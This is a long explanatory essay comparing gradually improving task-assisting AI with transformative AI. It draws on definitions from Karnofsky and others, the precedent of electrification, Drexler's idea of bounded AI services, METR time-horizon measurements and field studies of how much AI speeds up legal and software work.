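# Incremental task-assisting AI as an alternative to transformative AI

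## What is task-assisting AI, and how does it differ from transformative AI?

Task-assisting AI makes particular pieces of work faster or cheaper while people set, connect and check that work, and it improves gradually. For example, a lawyer might use such a system to review supplier contracts. The system marks the clauses in each contract that depart from the client's usual terms. The lawyer decides which of them matter, negotiates with the supplier and is responsible for the result. If reviewing takes ten hours of a forty-hour week and the system halves that, the lawyer saves five hours, an eighth of the week, and the other thirty hours of work are unchanged.

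Now suppose that an AI system ran the whole law practice, from finding clients to negotiating, filing and billing, with no lawyer involved, or that AI systems did all the research in a scientific field, from reading the literature to designing the experiments. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) gives research of this kind as one mark of transformative AI, which it defines as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky was writing for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that planned to make the risks of advanced AI a priority.

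"Task-assisting" describes how AI enters people's work, and "transformative" describes how much the world changes as a result, so by definition the same AI can be both.

"Task-assisting AI" is a loose term for several related ideas from different authors: the separate AI services that K. Eric Drexler proposed in place of one general agent, the argument that Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make in AI as Normal Technology, and the slow-progress scenario in a forecasting survey by Karger and colleagues. These authors differ on how large AI's eventual effect will be.

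### Tasks, jobs and agents

A task is a type of work, such as reviewing a contract, and a job is a bundle of tasks. AI augments a worker when it raises their output on a task they still do, and it automates the task when it does it in their place. Which term applies depends on how narrowly the task is defined. For example, a system that does the first read-through of a contract automates that step, and so augments a lawyer whose task is the whole review.

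The number of automated tasks is a poor measure of transformation. The investor Vinod Khosla proposed a working definition of transformative AI as AI that can do 80% of the tasks in 80% of jobs. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2024) object in *The Economics of Transformative AI* that people keep changing what they do, and that machines have probably already taken over more than 80% of the tasks people did in 1800.

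An agent is an AI system that plans and carries out many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. Agents can be either task-assisting or transformative. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, describe them as able both to augment people and to substitute for them. A lawyer might have an agent compare two hundred contracts overnight, then review its findings in the morning. The agent is still assisting, because the lawyer set the work and checks it. If the lawyer starts checking only one finding in a hundred, and later only the monthly totals, "assistance" becomes a less accurate description, but there is no obvious point at which it stops applying.

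A general-purpose technology is one that most industries use, that keeps improving and that prompts further inventions. Electricity is the standard example. *AI and the Economy* (2026) classifies AI as one too, and suggests that the inventions AI makes possible may matter much more than its immediate effect on productivity. But calling AI a general-purpose technology is a fairly weak claim. David and Wright looked at a list of candidates from the waterwheel to the laser in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999), and worried that there were too many for each to have been a separate revolution.

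### How large a change counts as transformative

Karnofsky gave two definitions. The short one compares the change with the agricultural or industrial revolution and stops there. Under the longer one, AI has to fit at least one of these descriptions:

- AI systems could do all the necessary work of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that goes on to drive a change of that size.
- AI systems could do, unaided and at about the cost of employing people, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or over half of its wages.
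- A technology that consists of AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, becomes the main driver of a change of that size.

He thought that AI which met the longer definition would quite likely meet the short one, but noted that neither strictly implies the other. Because the longer definition is partly about what AI can do, AI able to do most jobs at human cost would meet it as soon as it existed. It would meet the short definition, which is about what actually happens, only once employers, customers and the law had allowed it into enough of those jobs to change the world that much.

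Economists also use "transformative AI" in both senses, sometimes for a technology and sometimes for an outcome. Brynjolfsson and colleagues distinguish "artificial general intelligence", a technology that can do any intellectual task a person can, from "transformative AI", which is an outcome. Yet when the same three economists organised a conference on transformative AI in September 2025, they asked the contributors to assume a "country of geniuses in a data center". Agrawal and colleagues explain the phrase as millions of systems that match or surpass the best human minds in nearly all cognitive fields and work 10 to 100 times faster. This describes a technology, and the contributors had to work out how much that technology would change the economy.

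Open Philanthropy found that most people who encountered its definition of transformative AI thought it meant a much smaller change, perhaps because talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" is so common. In a later note, it charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The transition that followed the industrial revolution was a far larger change on these measures than the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution, the two world wars, or the "second" and "third" industrial revolutions implied by talk of a fourth.

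Other writers have set a lower threshold or no clear threshold at all. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2022) compares four definitions and finds all of them somewhat ambiguous. Dafoe wrote of radical changes in welfare, wealth or power, but gave no measure of "radical". Horowitz placed transformative AI anywhere between AI for a narrow task and superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field), a range that includes almost everything of interest. Karnofsky's definition and one by Zhang and Dafoe both refer to the industrial revolution, but neither explains how to recognise a comparable change.

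Under their own proposal, a change is transformative only if it is practically irreversible, meaning that no group could undo it, however motivated and well equipped. Such changes fall into three levels, depending on how broad and how extreme they are.

- Narrowly transformative AI could irreversibly change one domain, as nuclear weapons changed warfare.
- Transformative AI could change most of the important aspects of life and society, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did. A general rise in productivity would be one sign of it.
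- Radically transformative AI could do all this and also shift the measures of human progress and well-being as drastically as the agricultural or industrial revolution.

Karnofsky uses "transformative AI" for what Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone call "*radically* transformative AI". They use plain "transformative AI" for AI that brings a change only as large as the one electricity brought. Karnofsky's stricter sense is the relevant one here, because AI used as an assistant could plausibly bring about a change as large as electricity did.

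### Three questions that people run together

*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) contrasts AI as a continuation of steam engines, electricity and computing with AI as a "transformative rupture". The paper sensibly examines where AI stands on both curves rather than forcing a choice. But the contrast links steady progress with modest effects and sudden progress with enormous ones. The steam engine fits this pattern poorly, because it helped drive the Industrial Revolution, the usual benchmark for transformative change. It is clearer to ask separately whether capability grows smoothly, whether people keep directing the work, and whether the total effect is small.

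Smoothness concerns the technology alone. A capability jump is a sudden rise in what AI can do, either well above the earlier trend or into a new kind of work. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* offers a usable test, which is that progress is ordinary as long as simple scaling models, which extrapolate performance from the resources used in training, keep predicting it correctly. Smooth progress can still be fast. A quantity that doubles every year never jumps, but after ten years it is about a thousand times larger.

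Human direction concerns how work is organised, and it is less closely linked to the size of AI's effect than it seems. Karnofsky required only that AI *could* do the research unaided. He thought that human scientists might remain an important complement to such systems, and that the two together might make faster progress than the systems alone. People could therefore still direct the work during a transformation. AI might also run law practices with no lawyers and still add little to growth, if the courts took as long as ever to hear a case. Economists use the term "bottleneck" for a task like this, which AI does not speed up and which limits the gain from the tasks AI does.

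Published estimates of AI's total effect on economic growth vary widely. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares several. Goldman Sachs estimated that wide adoption could raise world output by 7% over ten years relative to what it would otherwise be, or about 0.7 percentage points a year. Korinek and Suh's baseline scenario takes growth from about 2% a year to 18%, and the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner suggested 30% or more by the end of the decade. Some observers treat 30% a year, roughly ten times the average of the industrial age, as the threshold for transformative AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that threshold but doubt that any single indicator will mark a sharp boundary. In Korinek and Suh's scenario, growth rises ninefold even though full automation takes twenty years.

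*Economic Growth Under Transformative AI* reviews models in which fully automating production, so that machines can build more machines, raises growth dramatically. The amount of work that people keep for themselves therefore affects AI's total economic impact, and it may also affect how quickly that impact arrives. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats the pace of adoption as a separate point of dispute. It reports the argument that sufficiently capable systems could solve the problems of their own deployment, which would make the slow spread of earlier technologies a bad guide to how fast AI will spread. That argument assumes AI that acts largely without direction, so it has little force for task-assisting AI, such as a tool that runs only when a lawyer opens a file.

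Brynjolfsson and colleagues restate Karnofsky's concept of transformative AI but add the condition that the change takes much less time than the earlier revolutions did. Karnofsky's own two definitions contain no such condition, and elsewhere he says only that AI would "possibly" transform the economy quickly. The condition matters a lot for task-assisting AI because it rules out a transformation that builds up over a century, whatever its size. Without it, whether small improvements could add up to a transformation is an empirical question.

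### Electricity as a test case

*AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) dates the breakthrough in electricity to 1879–82, the years of Edison's lamp and the Pearl Street power station in New York. Two decades later, the effect on output was still hard to find. David (1989) wrote that people in 1900 might well have said they saw dynamos "everywhere but in the economic statistics". It took until around 1919 for electricity to supply just over half of the power in US manufacturing, and by 1929 it supplied nearly 80%.

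According to David and Wright, total factor productivity in US manufacturing (output for a given quantity of labour and capital) had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year, and growth picked up in 13 of the 14 major groups of industries. The gains were delayed partly because factory owners had serviceable plants built for steam and water power, and at first they often just added electric motors, each turning a shaft that drove a group of machines. The larger gains came from new plants in which every machine had its own motor. Owners could then put everything on one floor and arrange the machines in the order that materials moved through them. A contract-review tool in an otherwise unchanged law practice is somewhat like an electric motor added to an old plant.

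A technology can spread gradually, under human direction throughout, and still change an economy, so calling AI a "normal technology" does not imply that its effects will be small. In explaining AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity and expect profound effects. They call it normal because they expect those effects to arrive slowly, even if capability advances fast.

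David and Wright attribute part of the productivity growth of the 1920s to the labour market rather than to electricity, because the end of mass immigration from Europe had made workers more expensive and employers more selective. Total factor productivity across the whole private economy rose by about 22% over the decade, or 2% a year, which is large only by ordinary standards. A repeat of electrification would leave growth within its historical range, since that range already includes electrification.

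The industrial revolution is the better precedent for a gradual change of the largest size. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone date it in Britain from the middle of the eighteenth century to the middle of the nineteenth, about a hundred years. Open Philanthropy says the revolution's eventual effect may have been all but guaranteed by 1810, when most of that effect was still to come. No single invention produced it, and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone attribute changes on this scale to clusters of technologies. They also suggest that AI may itself be such a cluster, since the term covers language processing, computer vision and robotics, among other things.

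The definition of task-assisting AI specifies smoothness and direction but not the size of the effect, while Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI specifies only the size. Several mixed cases are therefore possible.

| Outcome | Does capability grow without jumps? | Do people keep directing the work? | Is the total effect small? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-assisting AI with ordinary growth | Yes | Yes | Yes, or at most electricity-sized |
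| Transformative AI | Yes or no | Yes or no | No |
| Mixed: small improvements under human direction add up to a transformation | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mixed: AI takes over most jobs step by step | Yes | No | No |
| Mixed: AI works unaided, but bottlenecks hold growth back | Yes or no | No | Yes |
| Mixed: capability jumps, but firms adopt it slowly | No | Yes, for a long time | Yes, at first |

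## What can such a system do, technically, and what can it not do?

A tool that helps a lawyer review contracts does a bounded task, relies on a person to start it and check the result, becomes less reliable as the work gets longer, and learns little from doing the job. A system can lose one of these traits and keep the others.

### The technical profile of an assistant

A task is bounded if someone has specified in advance its inputs, its intended output and when the work is finished. The lawyer's tool takes a contract and the client's usual terms, and returns a list of unusual clauses. Most office work is less clearly defined. The journalist Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that real tasks connect to other tasks, often involve other people, and have goals that change along the way. A system working without these bounds would have to find out what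 the problem is. For example, it might have to notice that the client is about to lose its main supplier, which makes a clause-by-clause review the wrong job.

Having a person start the work is mostly a choice, since the firm could set the same tool to run every night on whatever contracts arrive. Checking is harder to give up. The firm can safely stop checking the work only if mistakes are rare or do little harm, or if the system catches its own mistakes about as well as the lawyer would. Systems can do this most easily where a computer can test the result, as it often can with code. Training has a similar limit. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, has driven gains in code and mathematics but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue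 on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). AI therefore tends to improve fastest on work that is already easy to check.

AI systems are less reliable on long tasks because they have more chances to fail. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee et al., 2026) describes a task as a series of critical steps in which one fatal error spoils the result. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, a ten-step task succeeds about 90% of the time and a hundred-step task only 37%. People also make mistakes, but they notice and repair many of them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the second *International AI Safety Report* that leading systems struggle to recover from basic errors in longer workflows. A system could become reliable on long tasks by repairing its errors or by making far fewer of them. If each step succeeded 99.9% of the time, the hundred-step task would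 succeed about 90% of the time.

Finally, training sets the numbers inside a language model, and they normally stay fixed while people use it. The lawyer's tool can read notes on last month's contracts if someone supplies them, but reviewing a thousand contracts does not by itself make it better at the next one, as it would a junior lawyer. To learn on the job, a system would need either a memory that keeps useful lessons over months or a way to retrain on its own work without learning its mistakes or putting one client's secrets into another client's file.

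### Drexler's picture of many services

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that advanced AI could develop as a large collection of bounded services, which he called comprehensive AI services. Much early writing had assumed a single agent that pursues its own goals. Machine translation was his example of a service that could become superhuman and stay safe. A good translator needs wide knowledge of the world, but its only task is to translate the text.

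Services like this could do most of the work of a law practice. One searches past cases, another writes a draft, a third checks the draft for errors, and a fourth predicts which terms the client would reject. The lawyer chooses between the options they produce. If no service exists for a task, the firm can get one from a service that develops new services. AI research also consists of tasks, so services can speed up the development of further services, and automation could in time reach nearly every task people do. No service needs a goal beyond its own task. Drexler argues that the whole system is not equivalent to one agent pursuing one objective, even if each part behaves rationally within its task.

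Drexler also separates learning from competence. A fleet of self-driving cars can pool its experience, and the developer can train one improved model for every car, so no single car has to learn as it drives. People can also keep control centrally. Drexler distinguishes taking part in AI research from guiding and monitoring it, and thinks people could guide and monitor it from outside without slowing it down.

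Drexler expected AI services to become superhuman at almost all tasks. As with task-assisting AI, each service would perform bounded tasks under human direction, but their total effect could grow as large as any agent's. He was therefore arguing that transformation could happen without a single AI agent with its own goals, not that it would never happen.

Drexler treated agents as one class of product among many, which fits the systems of 2026 fairly well, since companies now sell coding agents as products. But he defined services by what they do, not how developers build them, and developers have mostly built general models that can translate, review contracts and write code. Unlike a purpose-built translator, which can do little else, a general model keeps all its other abilities while it translates, so its bounds depend more on the instructions, data and permissions that people give it.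 Drexler warned that services could help someone build a dangerous agent, and called for further study of how to keep agent-like behaviour from emerging from a collection of services. Developers also face commercial pressure to build agents that do more on their own.

### Success rates on ordinary work

By definition, task-assisting AI improves without large jumps. Mertens and colleagues tested whether language models have improved this way on ordinary work. They contrast a "crashing wave", in which models quickly go from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding at a narrow set of tasks, with a "rising tide", in which success rates rise gradually across many tasks at once.

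The researchers started from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database of what workers in each occupation do. GPT-4 classified 11,768 of the database's 18,786 tasks as ones where a language model could save at least 10% of the time. The researchers then used GPT-5 to write short examples of these tasks, each containing all the information needed to do the work. They collected answers of up to 700 words from 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025. The results cover 6,648 tasks and 60,845 ratings.

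The raters lived in the United States and had worked for at least six months in the relevant occupation. Nobody told them the answers came from AI. They scored each answer from 1 to 9 by how a manager would view it. A score of 4 to 6 meant the answer was useful after editing, which Mertens and colleagues count as augmentation. A 7 meant it was just good enough to use without edits, an 8 meant it matched an average worker's answer, and a 9 meant it was better than an average worker's.

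Across all models and tasks, 60% of answers scored at least 7, about 50% scored at least 8, and 27% scored 9. Text-based legal tasks had the lowest share of answers scoring at least 7, at just under 50%. On tasks of about an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from 60% to 70% between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025. The failure rate halved every 2.2 to 2.8 years. At that pace, if 30% of answers fail today, about 15% will fail in two to three years.

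The success rate was 6.6 percentage points lower on tasks that took a person ten times as long, a surprisingly small difference. Newer models also outperformed older ones by about the same amount on short and long tasks, which is consistent with broad improvement across tasks.

Mertens and colleagues project that by 2030 models will complete 88–97% of the tasks to the minimum standard and 78–91% to the standard of a better-than-average worker. They describe this as an upper bound, because growth in computing power and improvements in algorithms may both slow. Krass's *How Much Will AI Impact Tomorrow's Workforce?* summarises an earlier edition, which used about 17,000 ratings and projected 80–95% by 2029. The newer edition uses more than three times as many ratings, but its projection is not much different.

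The setup made the task easier for the models than it would be for a real lawyer, who has to find the right files and ask the client what they want before writing anything. Murray's *How will AI automation hit* reports Mertens's own warning that a 60% success rate does not mean firms can or should automate 60% of tasks today. The newest models in the data date from August 2025, so the results cannot rule out a jump in performance in 2026.

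### Time horizons on software work

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of task a model can complete. It pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It runs each model six times on each task and fits a curve of the model's success rate against the time people took. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the fitted success rate is 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this measures how hard the tasks are, not how long a model can work alone. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people.

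*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) adds that the doubling time may have shortened to four months in 2024. In Lee's account of METR's results, GPT-4 completed tasks of about 4 minutes in March 2023, o1 tasks of 40 minutes in December 2024, and Claude Opus 4.6 tasks of about 12 hours in February 2026.

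Horizons are much shorter at higher success rates. On METR's older set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. A lawyer who wanted to stop checking the AI's work would care more about the 80% figure, and even then one task in five would go wrong. METR publishes no 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks.

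On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% success rate across tasks therefore does not mean a 50% chance of success on each one. The average can rise smoothly while a model goes quite suddenly from failing to succeeding on a particular task. The gradual improvement that Mertens and colleagues call a rising tide may also hide some of these sudden changes, because they did not test whether a model would succeed again on the same example.

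METR's longest measurements are the least certain. In May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Estimating a horizon requires some tasks that the model cannot do, and by then few were left. The range for Claude Opus 4.6 already ran from 5 to 66 hours. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could be real or a statistical artefact.

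Equal proportional increases in the time horizon can also reflect unequal improvements in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks of about 2 minutes and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Much of the gain from GPT-4 to o1 fell within this easier range. The later gain to Claude Opus 4.6 did not, so the range cannot explain it.

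### Why slow and fast progress can both be true

In Mertens and colleagues' data, the failure rate takes more than two years to halve, yet the length of task that models can do at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months. Both figures come from the same equation. If $p$ is the chance of success, $T$ the time the task takes a person and $R$ the date of the model's release, then

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + \delta R + \beta \log_{10} T.$$

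The left-hand side is the log-odds of success. The coefficient $\delta$ is how much the log-odds rise each year, and $\beta$, which is negative, is how much they change when a task becomes ten times longer. At a fixed success rate, task length doubles every $0.30 \times |\beta| / \delta$ years. When length makes little difference to success, $\beta$ is close to zero, so the doubling time is very short even if success is improving slowly.

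Suppose a model succeeds at 60% of one-hour tasks and 53.4% of ten-hour tasks. If a new model succeeds at 60% of the ten-hour tasks, its "60% horizon" has gone from one hour to ten, but a user would notice only about seven more good answers per hundred ten-hour tasks. At the pace Mertens and colleagues measured, this 6.6-point gain takes about nine months.

They estimate a slope of −0.27 for their own tasks and −1.08 for METR's. The table compares the two slopes, assuming in both cases that log-odds rise by 0.36 a year, roughly the pace their results imply.

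| | Ordinary written tasks (Mertens and colleagues) | Software and research tasks (METR) |
|---|---|---|
| Slope for a tenfold increase in length | −0.27 | −1.08 |
| Success on a ten-hour task if success on a one-hour task is 60% | About 53% | About 34% |
| Time for task length to double | 2.7 months | About 11 months |

METR's actual doubling time is four to seven months, not eleven. Success on its tasks must therefore have risen by roughly 14 to 24 percentage points a year near the 50% mark, faster than success on ordinary written work. Comparing only the doubling times would suggest the opposite, which is why Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates.

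The reason the slopes differ so much is less clear. When Mertens and colleagues removed the shortest tasks from METR's data, the slope barely changed. Errors in their own estimates of task length could flatten the curve, but a typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference. They think the most likely reason is the type of work, since METR's tasks are more deterministic. The format may also matter, because the models they tested wrote a single answer of at most 700 words whether the task took a person one hour or ten, while METR's agents had to keep a long series of actions on track. If so, the flat curve is good evidence about drafting and advice but weaker evidence about agents.

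Even METR's figures do not suggest that most work will change suddenly. Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, was about eleven times its 80% horizon. If horizons double every four months and that ratio stays the same, the success rate on a typical task would take about fourteen months to rise from 50% to 80%.

### A jump or a faster trend in 2026?

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests of AI) into one score. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports that the score has risen steadily for years, and that each rise of about five points has corresponded to a doubling of METR's 80% horizon. That horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model can complete with 80% reliability. A steady rise in the index is therefore compatible with exponential growth in the length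 of these tasks.

The rise has been faster at Anthropic. METR examined the company's internal data between August and October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic's own capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most useful. The index covers work that is easy to verify, so it may overstate the improvement on work that is harder to verify.

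Whether this was a jump depends partly on which models are counted. The blogger thezvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit a single step up at Claude Mythos with no other change in pace. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development.) Adding Anthropic's unreleased models makes the pattern look more like a lasting acceleration. Customers have access only to the released models, so they could see a jump even if progress inside the company was smooth.

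The claim of "no large jumps" therefore holds up well for ordinary written work until August 2025. The evidence on the strongest systems of 2026 points to faster progress and possibly one jump, but it is too early to tell which description fits better.

### Which traits remain in late 2026

The strongest systems are still unreliable on long tasks, although they are improving quickly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents completed the company's own research tasks without help. Between March and October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Both gains are much faster than the 8 to 10 points a year that Mertens and colleagues measured. But in October, doubling the length of a task lowered success by about 11 points, a larger drop than Mertens and colleagues found for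 a tenfold increase.

Naam uses company data of this kind to argue that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. He puts the 80% horizon on real internal tasks at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, compared with about 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview on METR's chart. Extrapolating from index scores gives a horizon 33 times as long as his OpenAI estimate. Some of this gap comes from how people time the tasks. METR's times are closer to a new hire's than to those of someone who knows the project, and Naam notes that an expert in the field may be up to ten times faster. Even after allowing for the full tenfold difference, the extrapolated horizon would be about three times as long as his estimate. Naam also adjusted the OpenAI figure for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, so it is only a rough estimate.

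AI can now do longer bounded tasks, but it remains weak at work that requires judgment about what to do. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements. Newsroom America reports that METR had added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. But when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are only two kinds of task, both chosen for their relevance to AI research, but they are more like deciding what a client needs than finding a bug.

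The work these models can do is also still limited when measured by cost. METR had six models try to speed up the training of a small language model, the goal of a public contest in which people had already made 82 improvements. It then compared how much models and people would each have to spend to achieve the same gain. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the models were better value only up to a certain budget, which ranged from $0 to $3,300 depending on the model. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements of about 1% and 1.5% respectively. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the AI-generated ideas could in principle go into the project, but that many were not very original. The test covered only one heavily optimised problem, where further gains were hard for anyone.

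People still direct most of the work, even at the companies with the best models. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI contributes to research mainly by assisting people, not by working fully autonomously, though METR saw signs that autonomous contributions would soon play a larger part. At OpenAI, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, but on only 35% of tasks in launching them and 25% of tasks in writing code for the systems that serve its models. People may be checking less of the work, however. In October, the tenth of OpenAI's researchers who used AI most each used at least $23,000 worth a day at list prices. One person could probably review only a small part of what an agent produces for that money.

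There is less evidence about learning on the job. METR runs each task six times independently, so a model cannot learn from one attempt to the next. People who already know a project have a large advantage, which suggests that this kind of learning is very valuable. Written notes and saved files can supply some of it, and developers can add more when they train the next model. Systems in use therefore improve through central training, much as Drexler expected, rather than from case to case as a junior lawyer does.

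## How much faster does it make the work?

AI usually makes people faster at particular tasks. Bengio and colleagues put the typical productivity gain at 20–60% in controlled studies, where volunteers do a set task, but at 15–30% in most field experiments, where people do their ordinary jobs. Some results fall well outside both ranges, and in one randomised trial AI slowed people down.

These ranges are approximate, partly because some researchers time a task while others count how much people produce. Someone who finishes a task in 40% less time can do 67% more of it in an hour, so the same improvement looks larger when measured by output than by time.

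### Why controlled studies find larger gains

Controlled studies mostly use tasks that suit AI. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) describes an early trial of GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as a programmer types. Programmers had to write a simple web server as quickly as possible, a task that has a clear finish and requires little knowledge of anyone else's code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that experiments on isolated coding tasks have found speedups of 21–56%.

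*AI and jobs* (Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) found that over 70% of experiments used simple, well-defined tasks. The paper counts a task as complex if it meets at least three of four conditions: it needs specialised knowledge, its goal is ambiguous, a failure in one part can spoil the whole, and it depends on a lot of context. Much professional work is complex in this sense, but far fewer experiments cover it.

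Their review includes an experiment by Choi and colleagues in which law students using GPT-4 took 22% less time on average to draft documents such as a contract and a client memo. Stronger and weaker students both saved time.

In a workplace, people also have to fit AI into existing systems and habits. Some hardly use it, and the AI often lacks information that everyone in the office knows. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues attribute the smaller gains in the field to these kinds of difficulties. They report that gains are generally even smaller in natural experiments, where researchers study a change they did not arrange.

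### Novices and experts

The best-known early field study, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), followed about 5,000 customer-support staff at a company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant suggested replies during text chats with customers. The researchers compared staff who already had it with staff who did not, and estimated that it raised problems solved per hour by about 15%. The gain was about 30% for the least experienced and least skilled staff, and close to zero for the best. The assistant ran on a model older than ChatGPT, so the exact figures are now mostly of historical interest.

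Novices often gain most on simple tasks, but they do not always learn much. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that some may submit the AI's answer unchanged, which is closer to automation than to assistance. On complex tasks the evidence is mixed, and in some studies the more skilled workers gain more.

For METR's first trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who already knew the work well, having spent an average of five years on their projects. The developers completed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly allowed or prohibited AI on each one. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

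The developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when the developers could use AI.

The trial was small, and the 95% confidence interval for the increase in completion time ran from 2% to 39%, so it is fairly weak evidence about the size of the slowdown. It also covered only experts working on projects they knew well. It is much stronger evidence that people can misjudge how much AI helps them, and can even mistake a slowdown for a speedup. Surveys that ask workers how much time they save are open to the same error.

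METR started a larger trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, covering more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the original developers (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and by 4% for the new ones (from 15% less to 9% more). Both estimates suggest a speedup, but both confidence intervals include zero.

METR considers these figures unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Another completed none of the tasks for which METR had ruled out AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made this problem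 worse.

The trial probably left out the developers and tasks that AI helps most, so METR thinks the true speedup is likely to be larger than its estimate. It was also unclear how many hours some tasks had taken, because developers ran an AI agent on them and did something unrelated while they waited. The slowdown measured in early 2025 is no longer good evidence about current tools, but the newer trial does not provide a reliable figure to replace it.

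### A company that tried to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of doubling their productivity with AI within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before anyone merges it into the main version. The company gave He and colleagues its records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

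Output roughly doubled. Among the 564 developers who were active in at least three months, the average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. But this ratio also reflects everything else that changed at the company over that year.

To estimate the effect of AI itself, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, then subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use had not changed in the same months. Their main estimate is that by April 2026 AI had raised a developer's output to 1.46 times its earlier level. About 12% came at once, when a developer first used the tools, and the rest came gradually as developers used them more.

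The size of this effect is quite uncertain. Developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, and a productive developer may use AI more because they have more to do. Estimates of the average effect over all the months after adoption range from about 14% to 42%, depending on the statistical method. The two lowest estimates, 14% and 18%, are not clearly distinguishable from zero, although He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows over time.

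A target like this also gives developers a reason to split their work into smaller pull requests, but he and colleagues found little sign that they did. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the number of new features and bug fixes rose faster than the total. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. These figures don't measure how useful the extra code was, since AI can easily write more lines than a task needs.

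Junior and senior engineers gained by similar amounts, unlike the customer-support staff. The age of the code made more difference. AI raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% could be due to chance. This is broadly consistent with the METR trial, in which experienced developers were slower with AI on mature projects. But the newer projects also used more modern technology, so age may not fully explain the difference.

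The company was a favourable place to test AI because it did not limit spending on the tools and had many new projects. He and colleagues therefore suggest treating their results as an upper bound for the industry. They cite a study of 16,223 Microsoft engineers who produced roughly 40% more pull requests in the weeks when they used AI most, and a public-sector study that found no significant change.

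### From written code to finished software

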